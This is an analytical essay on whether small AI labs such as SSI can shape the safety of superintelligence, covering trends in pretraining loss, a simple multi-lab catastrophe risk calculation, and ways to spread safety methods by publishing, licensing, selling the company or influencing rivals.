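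Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster. OpenAI would need more than three years to get from 0.76 to 0.69 at the old rate, but about five months at the new one.

The faster rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the fall since February is partly a one-off, and progress should slow once OpenAI has used up the delayed improvements. This explanation is plausible and does not depend on self-improving AI.

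Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although later stages of training greatly improved OpenAI's models in those years. He also reported the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures of capability do not show a similar break in the trend. METR tentatively attributes this difference to variation in how well models use several words of output to work through a problem.

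So the sevenfold figure probably overstates how much faster AI as a whole is improving. But a neolab would still lose if the leaders only continued at the pace METR measured with its tasks. If AI is also speeding up research at the large companies, their better models will help them stay ahead. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration.

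### If several companies succeed at once

Building superintelligence first might not be enough for a small lab, because Sutskever expects several superintelligences to appear at about the same time. One safe system would not stop the others from causing harm unless it could defend people against them.

Suppose SSI and four other companies each build a superintelligence, and each system has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If SSI makes its own system perfectly safe and the other four don't change, the chance falls to about 19%. If SSI instead finds a method that halves each system's risk and all five companies use it, the chance falls to about 12%.

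In this example, an imperfect method that everyone uses protects people better than a perfect one that only SSI uses. A neolab could therefore matter a great deal without leading the race, if other companies build its safety work into their systems.

### Publishing, licensing or showing that it works

Publishing is the simplest way to spread a safety method. It costs little and works even if the lab later fails. But companies will adopt a method more readily if it doesn't make their models slower or more expensive. LawZero's guardrail could nearly double the computing bill, so companies would probably adopt it only if a law required it or after a serious accident.

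SSI's idea could spread more easily, because if better generalisation makes a model both more capable and easier to align, rivals will want it for commercial reasons. But they might adopt the learning method and put less effort into teaching the right values.

A lab could license such a method instead of publishing it. The contract might require every buyer to let outside evaluators test its models before release. Licensing would earn SSI money and let it keep some control over how others used its work. But SSI would lose some of the secrecy it values, since the buyers' engineers would have to understand the method.

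A licence is valuable only while rivals can't reproduce the licensed method themselves. Patel suggested that once a neolab released a product based on the right approach, other companies would see how to copy it. Sutskever thought they would not see how it worked, but said "it will be clear that something different is possible, and that is information". Rivals would then start looking for the method.

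A successful demonstration could therefore speed up the race before other labs had adopted the safety work behind it. SSI would then have changed how others build superintelligence, possibly for the worse. It could reduce this risk by offering rivals its safety research when it demonstrates the system.

### Selling the company

A large company that bought a neolab could give the lab's researchers far more computing power and put their work into a leading model. Sutskever turned down that chance when Meta tried to buy his lab.

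Sutskever kept control of SSI's research by refusing to sell to Meta, but he gave up one way of getting it into a large company's models. Meta might not have used the research. Even inside OpenAI, the Superalignment team struggled to get the computing power it needed. A neolab's founders could ask for stronger terms in a sale, such as a fixed safety budget and a right to publish, but they would have to do so before signing, because afterwards the buyer would control their computers and their jobs.

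A company can also hire a neolab's staff without buying it. People take their knowledge with them, but a new employer may give them different work. Sutskever said Gross was the only person from SSI to join Meta. Meta therefore probably learned less about SSI's research than it would have by buying the company.

In Radical Ventures' worst scenario, the money runs out, the staff leave for larger companies and nobody can use the technology they leave behind. This would be especially wasteful at SSI if it had still published nothing. SSI could guard against that waste by having an outside organisation hold its safety research and publish it if the company closes.

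### Changing what rivals do

Companies also copy each other's safety practices. OpenAI published its pre-training record on 22 November 2026, and Pachocki wrote that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the disadvantage of telling competitors where OpenAI stood. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and said he was "responding in kind". Mowshowitz had publicly called on Anthropic to do this, so OpenAI's example was not the only pressure.

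So far, the exchange has produced more openness but no limits. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but warned that pre-training loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

A small lab would find it harder to start such an exchange. Anthropic competes directly with OpenAI and has an obvious interest in OpenAI's results, while a neolab with a weak model has less to offer in return. Large companies can also influence small ones. For example, Thinking Machines tested Inkling without its safeguards after OpenAI had run a similar test on one of its own models.

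The best example of a young lab changing its rivals' safety practice predates the neolabs. Anthropic was two years old when it published the scaling policy that other companies later imitated. The idea was easy to copy, which helped it spread, because each company could write its own policy and set its own thresholds. This freedom also made the idea weak, because competitors could adopt a policy without matching Anthropic's promise to pause.

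A neolab might have more influence if it worked on a problem that the large companies' measures miss, such as how quickly a system like Sutskever's student learns after release. SSI could develop a test of learning speed and share it with other companies without revealing how its own system learns. OpenAI and Anthropic would have a reason to use the test if they started building models that learn on the job, and regulators could use it to decide when such a model needs retesting.
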